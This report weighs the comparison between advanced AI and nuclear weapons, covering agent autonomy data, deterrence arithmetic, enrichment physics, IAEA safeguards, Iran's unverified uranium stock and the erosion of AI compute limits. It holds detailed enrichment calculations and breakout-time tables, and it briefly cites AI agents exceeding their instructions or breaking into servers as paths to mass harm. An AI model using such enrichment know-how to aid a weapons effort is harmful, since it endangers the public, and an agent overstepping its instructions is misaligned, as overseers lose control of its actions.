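# AI agents, instability and nuclear-scale risk: how far the nuclear comparison holds and what safeguards it suggests

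## Background on deterrence, stability and AI agents

An AI agent is an AI system that uses tools to pursue a goal over many steps, with little or no human approval of each step. Since 2023 many scientists, officials and company heads have compared advanced AI with nuclear weapons, some to convey how dangerous it might become and others to find a model for controlling it. Judging the comparison requires some knowledge of how AI agents work and how nuclear-armed states avoid attacking one another.

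### What AI agents are and how independently they work

An agent runs on a language model, the same kind of program that powers a chatbot. If someone asks a chatbot how to get an appointment at the motor-vehicle office, it explains how, and the person then has to book it. An agent given the same errand opens a web browser, finds the nearest office, checks the free slots, fills in the form and adds the date to the person's calendar. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, which announces a frontier model (one of the most capable AI models of its time), lists this errand and apartment hunting among its examples.

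An AI agent works in a loop. Software around the model, called a scaffold, gives it access to tools such as a browser, a file system or an email account. The model writes a command, the scaffold runs it and returns the result as text, and the model uses that result to write its next command. This continues until the model stops or a person steps in. An agent can therefore send an email or delete a file by mistake before anyone steps in, whereas a chatbot's mistake stays on the screen until someone acts on it.

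Researchers have no agreed definition of an agent. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) counts any AI system with tools that let it take actions, even if a person approves every step. In the study's data on Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, the agent worked for a median of about 45 seconds between human inputs. The longest stretches, one in a thousand, grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between late September 2025 and early January 2026. New users let the agent run without manual approval in roughly 20% of sessions, compared with more than 40% for users who had completed 750 sessions. The experienced users also interrupted more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users, so they seem to have moved from approving each step to watching the agent and intervening.

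Across the wider traffic from Anthropic's customers, 73% of tool calls appeared to have some human involvement, and 0.8% appeared irreversible. Humans appeared to be involved in 67% of calls on the most complex tasks, compared with 87% on the simplest. Claude classified the calls, and Anthropic could not see what its customers reviewed afterwards. The figures are nearly a year old, and their trend suggests that people now give agents more latitude.

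An AI agent's "time horizon" measures how hard a task it can finish, not how long it runs. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, measures difficulty by how long a task takes a human expert. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method. Testers time experts on each task, fit a curve that relates an agent's chance of success to the human time, and find the task length at which that chance is 50%. A two-hour time horizon therefore means the agent has a 50% chance of finishing a task that takes an expert two hours. The agent usually finishes such a task several times faster than the expert would.

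By May 2026 the best models had become too capable for METR's tasks, and METR warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. METR's November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), used longer and more open-ended tasks. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that recent models, including GPT-6 Astra, can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of task models can finish doubles roughly every 3.6 months. At that pace, it would grow tenfold in a year.

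Those tasks mostly have checkable answers. METR also asked models to design new tests of AI, which requires judgment, and its staff considered none of the results useful (Newsroom America, *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks*, 2026). Models also fell short on ordinary office work. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tried six models on real tasks from the research group Epoch AI, and none met the group's standard for an employee.

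OpenAI has reported both progress and limits in automating research. In September it announced in *Research acceleration* (2026) that it had built an automated "research intern" that can carry out well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People at the company still set the priorities and decide what to deploy. Two months later, according to Udinmwen's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026), OpenAI reported that agents completed 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks without help, but failed 75% of the time on complex coding for the software that runs trained models.

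Naam (2026) argues from such data, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, that the famous curves are misleading. Extrapolating from benchmark scores gives a horizon of 26.7 hours at 80% success for 1 September 2026. Naam calculates that this is 133 times the horizon OpenAI saw in internal use, which was about 12 minutes. Comparing similar models reduces the ratio to 33. Critics have objected to the benchmark index used in the calculation and suggested that some of the internal tasks may have been impossible, but the gap is still too wide to ignore. At the end of 2026, an agent can often carry out a well-specified technical job of several days without anyone approving the steps, but it still fails about half the time on a messier job of a few hours.

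### Deterrence and stability between two states

Deterrence means preventing an attack by threatening harm that would outweigh anything the attacker could gain. It depends on what the attacker expects, so the threat has to be feasible and believable.

Suppose two rival states, A and B, each have 100 nuclear missiles in silos whose positions the other knows. Each missile carries one warhead, which has an 80% chance of destroying the silo it is aimed at. If A fires all its missiles, about 20 of B's survive and A has none left. If every missile instead carries three warheads, A can aim two at each silo using only 67 missiles. On average, four of B's missiles then survive (100 × 0.2 × 0.2), and A still has 33. Striking first is far more attractive in the second case, although the two arsenals are equal before the strike in both.

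B can solve this by hiding some of its missiles, usually on submarines. This gives B a *second-strike capability*, the ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons after a nuclear attack. When each state could destroy the other even after being attacked first, strategists call the situation *mutual assured destruction*.

*Crisis stability* means that neither side in a crisis, A or B, gains by striking first. Let S be the losses A expects if B strikes first, and F the losses A expects if A strikes first and B retaliates with what it has left. If A puts the chance that B is about to attack at p, and expects no war otherwise, then A's expected losses are p × S if it waits and F if it strikes. Striking first looks better to A only when p is greater than F/S.

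Suppose S is 50 million deaths. With B's submarines safe at sea, F might be 45 million, and A would have to be 90% sure of an attack before striking first reduced expected deaths. If A learns to track the submarines and F drops to 5 million, a 10% suspicion is enough. B can make the same calculation about A, and p rises further because each side knows the other is making it. The numbers are invented, and real leaders have moral and political reasons to hold back that the formula leaves out. But it shows two ways a technology can make a crisis more dangerous. It can raise p, for instance through a false warning, or lower F by making the other side's weapons easier to find and destroy.

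*Arms-race stability* concerns the years between crises. It holds when neither side has much reason to build more weapons because doing so wouldn't bring an important advantage. Missile defences can upset it. If A builds interceptors able to stop 20 missiles, a surviving force of 20 no longer protects B, so B's obvious response is to build more. A side that is falling behind may also be tempted into a *preventive attack*, which means attacking now because it expects its rival to be stronger later. This can happen even when nobody expects the rival to attack soon.

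### Nuclear arms control in 2026

Treaties have helped limit such pressures, but they are now in poor condition. New START, which capped the deployed strategic warheads of the United States and Russia at 1,550 each, expired in February 2026 without a successor. Perry World House, a policy institute at the University of Pennsylvania, names two main obstacles to a replacement: Russia's war in Ukraine, and American worry that China's nuclear build-up had left the US arsenal too small. In May, the review conference of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which most states have renounced nuclear weapons, ended without consensus, even though its chair had cut the draft down to the treaty's most basic principles.

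Nuclear-armed states have meanwhile focused on deterrence. President Trump announced the "Golden Dome" missile defence in January 2025, and in March 2026 President Macron disclosed plans to enlarge the French arsenal. China tested a missile in the Pacific in July.

Perry World House doubts that anyone can adapt arms control between two superpowers to three nuclear "peers". Arithmetic supports the doubt if each state insists on an arsenal as large as the other two combined. If the arsenals have sizes A, B and C, then A must be at least B + C, and B must be at least A + C. Adding the two conditions shows that both can hold only if C is zero. A state that is satisfied with a secure second-strike capability needs far fewer weapons, but American worry about China suggests that few states are.

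The institute is more hopeful about agreements on AI in the nuclear field. It argues that militaries adopt new technology slowly, so an agreement reached now would not be out of date within months.

### Three claims that need different evidence

People who warn about AI and nuclear-scale danger may mean any of three things, and an argument for one is often taken as an argument for all three.

One claim is that AI makes nuclear war more likely, for example by distorting a warning or hurrying a decision to fire. Perry World House holds that AI's military consequences "run through organizations rather than through the capabilities of any individual model". If that is right, the evidence has to come largely from inside military institutions. It would cover what they have connected to nuclear command and control (the people, procedures and machines for overseeing, authorising and using nuclear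 weapons), how officers treat a machine's advice, and how close past false alarms came to disaster. Simulated crises can add something about how models behave, but scores on coding tests add almost nothing.

A separate claim is that AI agents could cause harm on a nuclear scale without any nuclear weapon being used. "Nuclear scale" has no fixed threshold. Common estimates put the deaths at Hiroshima and Nagasaki between about 100,000 and 200,000, and a large nuclear war would kill many millions. *The Manhattan Project Mindset* (Gibbons, 2026) describes one path to such harm, in which malicious people use a model released by a company to develop biological weapons or attack vital infrastructure. In another, an agent exceeds its instructions without any malicious person directing it. Both paths need evidence for every step between the software and the deaths, including the physical steps. An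 agent breaking into a company's server is evidence that one step is possible, but not that the remaining steps would follow and kill a million people. In 2024, *AI and the A-bomb* (Klyman and Piliero) still listed the absence of mass deaths from AI as one difference between AI and nuclear weapons.

Finally, AI could upset the balance between states even if nothing malfunctions and no one misuses it. A state with much better AI might gain such an advantage in weapons, intelligence or economic strength that its rivals could no longer deter it. Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, finds this worry throughout the work on international security, along with proposals that borrow from deterrence. The best known is Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), under which states would sabotage any rival's AI project that threatened to dominate them. The danger depends on whether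 a lead in AI turns into usable power, how long it lasts, and whether rivals can see it coming. The dispute between Naam and the forecasters is therefore relevant, because a slow and visible advance leaves rivals time to adapt. Even so, a government that wrongly expects to be overtaken may still attack.

The claims overlap. For example, AI that could track submarines would shift the balance between states and, by lowering F, also make a nuclear crisis more dangerous. But the claims call for different remedies, because a promise to keep people in charge of every launch decision would do nothing to stop an engineered pathogen.

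### How the comparison with nuclear weapons spread

OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022, and it reached 100 million users within months. In 2023 leading AI scientists signed a one-sentence statement that placed the risk of extinction from AI "alongside other societal-scale risks such as pandemics and nuclear war". That year, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and colleagues proposed an international body for AI similar to the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects civil nuclear sites, and António Guterres, the United Nations Secretary-General, supported the idea. Klyman and Piliero recount that Altman has also suggested a domestic licensing body modelled on the American regulator of nuclear power plants.

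The 2023 statement used the nuclear comparison as a warning, but US officials and advisers soon used it as a precedent for building advanced AI first. In 2024 a commission that advises the US Congress on China recommended racing for advanced AI through a "Manhattan Project-like program", a reference to the wartime effort that built the first atomic bombs. In February 2025 the US energy secretary, Chris Wright, called the AI race "Manhattan Project 2".

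Scholars followed, and Hatz reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history, on subjects from wartime physicists' secrecy to reactor licensing. Most of the scholars who discuss the race between states avoid calling AI competition as a whole an arms race, since AI is a general-purpose technology and only some of its uses are weapons. By September 2026, Gibbons was calling the comparison "ubiquitous" in government rhetoric, policy debate and the press. It had prevailed over at least fifty other analogies, including electricity and contact with extraterrestrials.

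Gibbons thinks the nuclear comparison is leading to misguided policy, and Klyman and Piliero consider the differences between nuclear technology and AI more significant than the similarities. Hatz replies to such critics that a comparison can be useful even where it doesn't hold, because we can learn from finding out that a successful nuclear policy would fail for AI, and why.

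## How physics helps keep nuclear weapons in check

A state that wants a nuclear bomb needs kilograms of a material that does not occur in nature in usable form, whereas someone who has an AI model can copy the file in minutes. AI's closest equivalent to uranium is the advanced chip. The ease of copying is the usual reason for doubting that the nuclear record holds lessons for AI, but physics alone has not kept nuclear weapons in check. Several states evaded the inspectors, and others that could have built a bomb chose not to.

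### Why a bomb needs rare material

A nuclear explosion is a chain reaction. A neutron hits a nucleus of uranium-235 and splits it, which releases energy and two or three more neutrons. If two of those split other nuclei, the number of splittings doubles at each step. A step takes about a hundred-millionth of a second, and some 80 doublings would split every nucleus in a kilogram, so the reaction takes about a millionth of a second.

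Many neutrons escape through the surface of a lump of uranium or plutonium before they can split a nucleus. A smaller share escapes from a larger lump, because volume grows faster than surface area. The *critical mass* is the smallest amount in which each nucleus that splits causes, on average, one more to split. For a bare sphere, it is about 50 kg of uranium-235 or 10 kg of plutonium-239. Compressing the metal or surrounding it with a material that reflects neutrons lowers the critical mass, so a bomb can contain less than these amounts.

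Natural uranium will not explode, however much of it someone collects. Only 0.7% of it is uranium-235. Nearly all the rest is uranium-238, a slightly heavier form that absorbs neutrons or slows them too much to split it. Some reactors run on natural uranium because graphite or heavy water slows the neutrons much further, and very slow neutrons readily split uranium-235. But a reaction that depends on slow neutrons is too slow for a bomb, because the material would blow apart before much of it had reacted.

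A bomb-maker has to enrich uranium, raising its share of uranium-235, or make plutonium, which forms in a reactor when uranium-238 absorbs neutrons. Extracting the plutonium, called reprocessing, means dissolving intensely radioactive spent fuel behind heavy shielding. Allison and Herzog (2025) point out in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation* that enrichment and reprocessing give off detectable emissions or need large facilities, while a small laboratory may be enough to assemble the weapon. This is why inspectors concentrate on fissile material, the uranium or plutonium that can sustain a bomb's chain reaction.

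### Enrichment and warning time

Uranium-235 and uranium-238 behave alike in chemical reactions, so an enrichment plant has to separate them by weight, which differs by about 1%. Most plants use gas centrifuges, which spin a uranium gas very fast. The heavier uranium-238 drifts towards the wall, leaving the gas near the centre slightly richer in uranium-235. One centrifuge enriches the gas very little, so plants link hundreds or thousands of them, each feeding the next.

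Engineers measure the effort in separative work units (SWU). The calculation uses a "value function", where x is the share of uranium-235:

V(x) = (2x − 1) ln(x / (1 − x))

V is zero for an even mixture and rises as the mixture approaches either pure form, so it measures how well sorted a kilogram is. The separative work is the value of everything that leaves the plant minus the value of what went in:

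SWU = (product × V of product) + (tails × V of tails) − (feed × V of feed)

Suppose a state wants 25 kg of uranium-235 at 90% enrichment, which means producing 27.8 kg of uranium. It starts with natural uranium (0.711% uranium-235) and leaves 0.3% in the tails, the depleted uranium left over. Each kilogram of product requires (0.9 − 0.003) / (0.00711 − 0.003), or about 218.2 kg, of feed and leaves 217.2 kg of tails. The value function used to calculate separative work is 1.758 for the product, 5.771 for the tails and 4.869 for the feed, so each kilogram of product takes 1.758 + (217.2 × 5.771) − (218.2 × 4.869), or about 193 separative work units (SWU). The full 27.8 kg takes about 5,400 SWU and 6 tonnes of natural uranium.

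Most of the work of enriching uranium comes early. Among 1,000 atoms of natural uranium, about seven are uranium-235. To reach 4%, a typical level for reactor fuel, a plant has to remove about 825 of the other atoms. To get from there to 90%, it has to remove only about 167 more. The table gives the exact shares for a plant that would need a year to make the 27.8 kg from natural uranium.

| Starting material | Uranium needed | Work already done | Time left |
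|---|---|---|---|
| Natural (0.7%) | 6,100 kg | none | 12 months |
| Reactor grade (4%) | 670 kg | 66% | 4 months |
| 20% | 130 kg | 90% | 5 weeks |
| 60% | 42 kg | 98% | 9 days |

These times exclude rearranging the centrifuges, turning the gas into metal and building the weapon. Even so, a state with a stock of ordinary reactor fuel has an innocent explanation for two-thirds of the enrichment work. A plant ten times larger would take 12 days instead of four months.

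### How inspectors use the physics

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) builds its inspections around the "significant quantity", roughly the amount of material from which inspectors cannot rule out that someone could make a bomb, allowing for losses during production. *The IAEA's "Significant Quantity"* gives the current values as 8 kg of plutonium, 25 kg of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium (20% or more), and 75 kg of uranium-235 in less enriched uranium.

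Nuclear safeguards begin with accounting. Inspectors take what a plant held at the last count, add what came in, subtract what went out, and compare the result with what is there now. Measurement error limits the method. If a reprocessing plant handles 8 tonnes of plutonium a year and measures it to within 1%, the total could be wrong by 80 kg, which is ten significant quantities. Inspectors therefore also put seals on containers and cameras in the halls to check that nobody has moved the material since the last measurement.

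Inspectors can check a random sample of containers instead of opening every one. Suppose a plant has 100 cylinders and the operator has secretly emptied ten. An inspector who picks 20 at random has about a 90% chance of finding at least one of the ten, which is roughly the IAEA's target for detecting a significant diversion, according to Allison and Herzog. Inspectors also collect dust by wiping surfaces, because a few particles can show that a plant has enriched uranium further than its operator declared.

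Detection has to come in time for other governments to react. The IAEA's basic goals are detection within one month for ready-to-use plutonium and highly enriched uranium, three months for the same materials in spent fuel, and a year for low-enriched uranium.

*Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection* cites an argument by the Natural Resources Defense Council, an American environmental group, that the significant quantities for plutonium and highly enriched uranium are about eight times too high. If so, a state could divert enough for several bombs without reaching the threshold. The 20% line between low-enriched and highly enriched uranium is useful for sorting material, but the physics doesn't change abruptly there. A stock of 375 kg at just under 20% counts as one significant quantity and falls under the one-year detection goal. By the calculation above, it would yield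 nearly three significant quantities at 90%, with nine-tenths of the enrichment work already done.

### "Easy nukes"

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), the philosopher Nick Bostrom imagines a world without these facts to explore how much they have helped prevent nuclear terrorism and wider proliferation. The physicist Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933. Suppose he had found that anyone could set one off by passing a current through metal placed between two sheets of glass.

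In Bostrom's thought experiment, a nuclear weapon can be made from glass, metal and batteries. Szilard, having discovered this, would want to keep it secret, but he could hardly persuade colleagues to stop publishing without telling them why. If he convinced the US government, it could close physics departments, but the dismissed physicists would try to guess why, and scientists abroad would make the same discovery independently. Governments might then try to confiscate the materials, which are widely available. Even in the optimistic version, Bostrom expects many cities to be destroyed.

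The argument holds even if only a few people want to destroy a city. In an invented example, if ten million people could build such a bomb and one in 100,000 were willing to use it, there would be 100 attacks. The result depends heavily on how hard the bomb is to make. Bostrom also considers "moderately easy nukes", which take five semi-skilled people a year to make, and thinks most cities might survive. He thinks a pathogen that was equally hard to make but could kill billions from a single release would probably end civilisation within a few years, unless governments became far better at prevention, for example through mass surveillance.

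The record on small groups fits the claim that physics kept them from getting nuclear weapons. Both Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese cult, and al-Qaeda sought nuclear weapons and got none, though Aum made nerve gas and released it in the Tokyo subway. Physics explains less about why states lack the bomb. The Soviet Union tested one four years after the United States, and Bostrom judges that it would have needed only a year or two more without its spies. Today, according to Allison and Herzog, about ten advanced states know how to carry out every step of producing fissile material but have no bomb. They hold back for political reasons, including alliances and treaty obligations. The difficulty of making fissile material slows a capable state and makes its efforts easier to detect, but other governments have to use that time and information to stop it.

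### Where nuclear safeguards failed

Before 1991 inspectors mostly checked the sites and material that a state had declared. Iraq built a large secret programme outside those declarations, and the inspectors missed most of it. The programme included enrichment with electromagnets, a method that the United States had used during the Second World War and then dropped as inefficient. The Office of Technology Assessment's *Nuclear Safeguards and the International Atomic Energy Agency* (1995), written for the US Congress, describes how the aftermath of the 1991 Gulf War drew attention to the system's limits. Iraq had not yet made enough material for a bomb, so the physical difficulty of producing it had delayed the programme even though the inspections had failed. Governments responded with the Additional Protocol, which lets inspectors visit undeclared places, but only in states that accept it.

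In North Korea, inspectors did find the problem. In 1992 North Korea declared that it had separated a small amount of plutonium in a single campaign. Samples pointed to several campaigns, and North Korea refused access to two sites where inspectors might have settled the question. It froze its plutonium production under a deal with the United States in 1994, restarted after the deal collapsed in 2002, and tested a bomb in 2006. Other governments had more than a decade of warning but could not agree on a response that worked.

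A. Q. Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist, took centrifuge designs from the Netherlands in the 1970s and later sold centrifuge technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea through suppliers in several countries. Uranium isotopes were as hard to separate as before, but Khan's customers could skip years of development. Part of the protection that people credit to physics came from the inefficiency of early machines, and centrifuges made enrichment much easier to hide because they use far less electricity. Gaseous diffusion, the older method, takes about 2,400 kilowatt-hours per SWU, and modern centrifuges take about 50. Spread over a year, the 5,400 SWU in the example would draw about 1,500 kilowatts by diffusion and only 30 by centrifuge, as much as a couple of dozen American homes.

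Allison and Herzog count four clear cases of secret work uncovered since 1991: Iraq, North Korea, Iran's undeclared facilities in 2002 and the Syrian reactor that Israel destroyed in 2007. Their count cannot include any programmes that remain undiscovered.

### Iran since June 2025

Israel and the United States bombed Iran's nuclear sites in June 2025, and Iran suspended cooperation with the IAEA. The IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026) estimates that Iran had 9,875 kg of enriched uranium when the attacks began, including 441 kg enriched to up to 60%. That 441 kg alone is enough for ten significant quantities of 42 kg each. Shafaq News reports that the agency warned that the uranium it cannot verify would be enough for about ten weapons if Iran enriched it further.

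A deal on resuming inspections, signed in Cairo in September 2025, lasted until November. American and Israeli forces attacked again in February 2026. By mid-November 2026, inspectors had still not returned to any of the bombed sites, and in the previous quarter they had inspected only the Bushehr power plant (Murphy, 2026, *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume*). The IAEA also does not know the exact location of an enrichment plant at Isfahan (Reuters, 2026, *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says*). Iran declared the plant on 12 June 2025, and inspectors were due there the next day, when the bombing started.

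The agency's accounts have been incomplete for longer than that. Iran removed surveillance equipment in 2022, and the IAEA (2025) concluded that it could never restore its record of how many centrifuges Iran had made. Satellite pictures still help. Early in 2026 they showed regular traffic at the entrance to the Isfahan tunnels where Iran had stored its most enriched uranium, but they could not show what the vehicles were carrying.

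The bombing destroyed or badly damaged the three enrichment plants known to be running. That sets back any attempt to start from natural uranium. It matters less for the stock of uranium already enriched to 60%, because 98% of the enrichment work on it is done and a small undeclared plant could do the rest. The attacks also ended the inspections that had kept track of that stock.

Iran and the Western governments disagree about who is to blame. On 9 September 2026 the IAEA's board voted 23 to three, with eight abstentions, to report Iran to the UN Security Council, the first such report in 20 years according to ABC News' *UN nuclear watchdog board reports Iran to the UN Security Council* (2026). Iran says the alleged non-compliance stems from the attacks, according to Xinhua's *Iran slams IAEA board resolution referring nuclear issue to UN Security Council* (2026). The attacks partly explain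 why inspectors cannot get in now, but they cannot explain the board's original finding of non-compliance, which concerned failures since 2019 and came on 12 June 2025, a day before the first bombs fell. In the UK government's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement in Iran* (2026), four Western governments also cite the agency's view that no technical or safety reason now keeps inspectors out.

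### AI and hidden nuclear work

Allison and Herzog argue that AI could make secret nuclear programmes easier to run and easier to find. Language models might supply know-how that a state would otherwise need experienced staff for, such as how to arrange centrifuges or run a simulation in place of a visible test. 3D printers and computer-controlled machine tools might make parts that export controls now block. AI can also search satellite images and trade records for signs of a hidden plant, and the organisation that monitors nuclear tests already uses machine learning to tell explosions from earthquakes.

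They think concealment has the advantage in speed. Companies improve general-purpose AI continuously because it sells, while governments have tended to improve detection in bursts, after a crisis such as the discovery in Iraq. To explore the consequences, Allison and Herzog give concealment a score that starts at 20 and grows smoothly towards a ceiling of 120. Detection starts at 50 and gains a few points in years three and seven. They assume that a secret bomb programme begins somewhere once every 20 years on average, and that the chance of catching it never falls below 10%. This gives the following odds of at least one undetected attempt within ten years:

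| Concealment doubles every | Usual detection upgrades | Large, early upgrades |
|---|---|---|
| 3 years | 16% | near 0 |
| 2 years | 23% | 12% |
| 7 months | 33% | 32% |

If a wide gap also tempts more states to try, the figures in the bottom row rise to 76% and 59%.

Allison and Herzog do not offer these figures as forecasts, since the 33% in the table mostly reflects the assumed rate of attempts and the assumed 10% floor on the chance of detection. Once concealment is clearly ahead, those two assumptions give 0.05 × 0.9, or 0.045, expected undetected attempts a year. Over ten years that comes to at most 0.45, or a 36% chance of one or more, which is close to the 33% in the table. Comparing the rows is more useful, and suggests that better detectors reduce the risk if governments build them early and concealment improves slowly.

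The result then depends on whether AI can really hide a nuclear programme. The ceiling of 120 represents the limits that materials impose, but it is about twice the score that detection reaches with the usual upgrades, so those limits never keep concealment from outscoring detection. Montgomery, whom Allison and Herzog cite, is more sceptical and thinks states may struggle to absorb new technologies into their nuclear programmes, as they did with earlier equipment. Allison and Herzog reply that commercial AI is so common that most states will already have people who can use it. They may be right about the know-how, but a state still needs tonnes of uranium and a working enrichment plant, unless, like Iran, it already has a stock of uranium on which most of the enrichment work is done.

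Allison and Herzog have less hope that detectors would help in the fastest scenario. They recommend giving states fewer reasons to want a bomb, and restricting the AI itself through export controls and limits on releasing model weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained model.

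## What can and cannot be controlled in AI

Allison and Herzog would restrict AI through export controls on chips and limits on releasing model weights. Chips have to be made and shipped, whereas people can copy a file of model weights without anyone noticing.

A developer needs chips, electricity, data, training methods and skilled people to make a frontier model. Training produces the weights, and anyone with the weights and enough chips can run many copies at once. The table compares each of these with bomb-grade uranium.

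| | Scarce? | Production visible? | Countable? | Copyable? | Mostly civil use? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highly enriched uranium | Yes | Partly | By weight | No | No |
| Advanced AI chips | For now | At the factory | Yes | No | Yes |
| Electricity | In very large amounts | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Training data | The best of it | No | Roughly | Yes | Yes |
| Methods | Only while secret | No | No | Yes | Yes |
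| Skilled people | Yes | Partly | Roughly | No | Yes |
| Model weights | Only while secret | Large training runs | No | Yes | Yes |
| Running copies | Limited by chips | No | By the operator | Yes | Yes |

### The ingredients

Chips are the easiest ingredient to control. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry et al., 2024) explains that governments can detect chips in large numbers, count them and deny them to a buyer, and that very few companies make them. TSMC of Taiwan dominates production of the most advanced chips and depends on machines from a single Dutch company, ASML. Nuclear goods have more suppliers, with between six and 59 manufacturers for each dual-use item on the list of the Nuclear Suppliers Group, the states that coordinate nuclear export controls.

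In 2022, only about one in 400,000 chips made was an AI chip for data centres, so a rule could cover these chips without affecting phones and laptops. They are probably a larger share now. Epoch AI estimates in *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* (2026) that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has doubled every nine months since 2024.

A chip is a machine, though, so it corresponds to a centrifuge, and a data centre to an enrichment plant. They process data, which nobody can weigh. Chips also give off no radiation, so border guards cannot find smuggled ones with a radiation detector. Nor can inspectors learn which models were trained in a data centre by wiping dust off its walls.

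Large AI projects are hard to hide because they use so much electricity. Daley (2026), in *Proving the Negative*, points out that data centres and their power sources are visible, and that an agreement could require data centre owners to hand over usage logs. The largest data centre in operation in September 2026, Colossus 2, had an estimated 946 megawatts for its computers, according to Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026*. That is more than 30,000 times the 30 kilowatts that a centrifuge plant would draw to enrich uranium for one bomb in a year. But power use shows only that the chips are busy, and a data centre training a model to design drugs looks the same from above as one training a model to break into computers.

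Data, methods and people are much harder for governments to control. Anyone can copy data, and a researcher can take a training method to a new employer. The bomb's designers faced the same problem. Ankit Panda, a nuclear policy scholar, recalls in the Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Risks* (2026) that the Manhattan Project's scientists knew there was no single "secret" whose protection would stop the bomb from spreading. But the need for nuclear material slowed other states down. In AI, better knowledge can replace some of the material, because a developer with better methods needs fewer chips. As agents take over more of the research, a company can also copy some of its skilled labour.

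### The product

Training an AI model produces a file of learned numbers, called weights. A trillion weights at one byte each take up one terabyte. A file that size fits on a drive smaller than a phone, and a one-gigabit office connection can send it abroad in a little over two hours.

Nuclear safeguards rely on accounting to reveal a loss of material. Accounting would not reveal that someone had stolen a copy of an AI model's weights, because the owner would still have the original.

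Running copies of a model takes chips, so the chip supply limits how many can run. If one copy needs eight chips, a cluster of 32,000 chips can run 4,000 copies, and each copy can work on several tasks at once. This limit is rising quickly. Epoch AI's *Agentic inference capacity grew 4.6× in a year* (2026) estimates that all the AI chips sold by mid-2026 could run 4.6 times as much agent work as those sold by mid-2025. An outsider who counted every chip would know roughly how many agents could be running, but only the operators would know how many actually were.

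### How a compute limit wears out

Many proposals would place special rules on any training run above a set amount of compute. A US executive order of 2023, since revoked, set the threshold at 10^26 arithmetic operations. A leading chip of that year could do about 10^15 operations a second at best, and perhaps 4 × 10^14 in practice. At the lower rate, 10^26 operations would take about 32,000 chips three months.

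Better methods and data then lower the compute needed for the same ability. If the need falls by a factor of r each year, an ability that once took L operations takes this many after t years:

L(t) = L / r^t

With a threefold yearly fall, 10^26 becomes 10^26 / 27, or about 3.7 × 10^24, after three years.

Until recently, a common estimate of algorithmic progress was threefold a year. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* lists three figures close to it: a halving of compute every eight months from Epoch AI, a guess of fourfold a year from Anthropic chief executive Dario Amodei, and threefold a year from Gundlach and colleagues' *The Price of Progress* (2025). Epoch AI's figure is for the compute needed to train a model, while Gundlach and colleagues started from the price of running one, so the figures agree less than they seem to.

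The best current estimate, from Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, is higher, at about tenfold a year for training, with an 80% chance that the true figure is between twofold and fiftyfold. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, from the AI safety nonprofit MIRI, tracks the model that reaches each level of ability with the least compute so far, and finds that the compute required halves every two months.

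| Yearly fall in compute needed | What took 10^26 operations takes, after three years | Chips of 2023 needed |
|---|---|---|
| 2× (Epoch AI, low end) | 1.3 × 10^25 | 4,000 for three months |
| 3× (older estimates) | 3.7 × 10^24 | 1,200 for three months |
| 10× (Epoch AI, best guess) | 10^23 | 32 for three months |
| 50× (Epoch AI, high end) | 8 × 10^20 | 1 for three weeks |
| 60× (MIRI) | 4.6 × 10^20 | 1 for two weeks |

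The best guess is that 32 chips can do in 2026 what took 32,000 chips in 2023. If each chip draws about 1.3 kilowatts, including its share of the server and the cooling, the power needed falls from about 40 megawatts to about 40 kilowatts. That is close to what the centrifuge plant uses, and it would be about as easy to hide.

The amount of computation needed to reach a given level of AI capability is falling. Enriching enough uranium for a bomb now uses less electricity, but it still takes the same amount of separative work.

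Epoch AI acknowledges that the estimates are rough. Published figures range from 1.1-fold to 300-fold a year, because companies seldom disclose their training compute and models soon outgrow the benchmarks used to compare them. The erosion may also be slower for developers with few chips. In one experiment, the design behind today's language models was 6.3 times as efficient as an older design at 10^15 operations, but 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10^16. If other improvements work the same way, small developers gain less from them than large ones. Much of the progress probably comes from better data rather than new methods, and not everyone can get that data.

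A government can respond by lowering the limit, and Sastry and colleagues recommend reviewing such thresholds at least once a year. But to keep up with a tenfold fall, it would have to divide the limit by ten at each review. After three years the rule would apply to anyone with a few dozen chips, including university departments and small firms, and inspectors would have far more places to check.

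How much this matters depends on the danger. If the worry is that one state will pull far ahead of the others, a limit on the largest training runs stays useful, because the leader also gains from more chips. If the worry is a fixed ability, such as helping someone design a pathogen, the limit only delays its spread. Sastry and colleagues accept this and see compute controls as a way to influence when an ability spreads. They want governments and companies to use the delay to build defences with the more powerful models they still control.

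### Distillation and published weights

Two shortcuts let a developer avoid even the reduced cost. One is distillation, which means training a "student" model to imitate the outputs of a stronger "teacher". In Epoch AI's example, DistilBERT kept 97% of its teacher's abilities while using 3% of the teacher's training compute. At that ratio, a model trained with 10^26 operations could pass on most of its abilities to one trained with 3 × 10^24, far below the limit. Paid access to the teacher's answers may be enough, without any theft. DistilBERT's teacher was a small language model from 2018, so the ratio may be quite different for a frontier model.

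When a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone can download the model and run it on their own chips without having to train one. Running a model takes far less compute than training it, so a limit on training does not restrict these users. Sastry and colleagues find no obvious nuclear parallel. A leaked bomb design has often not been enough to build a bomb, whereas a person with moderate skill can use downloaded weights.

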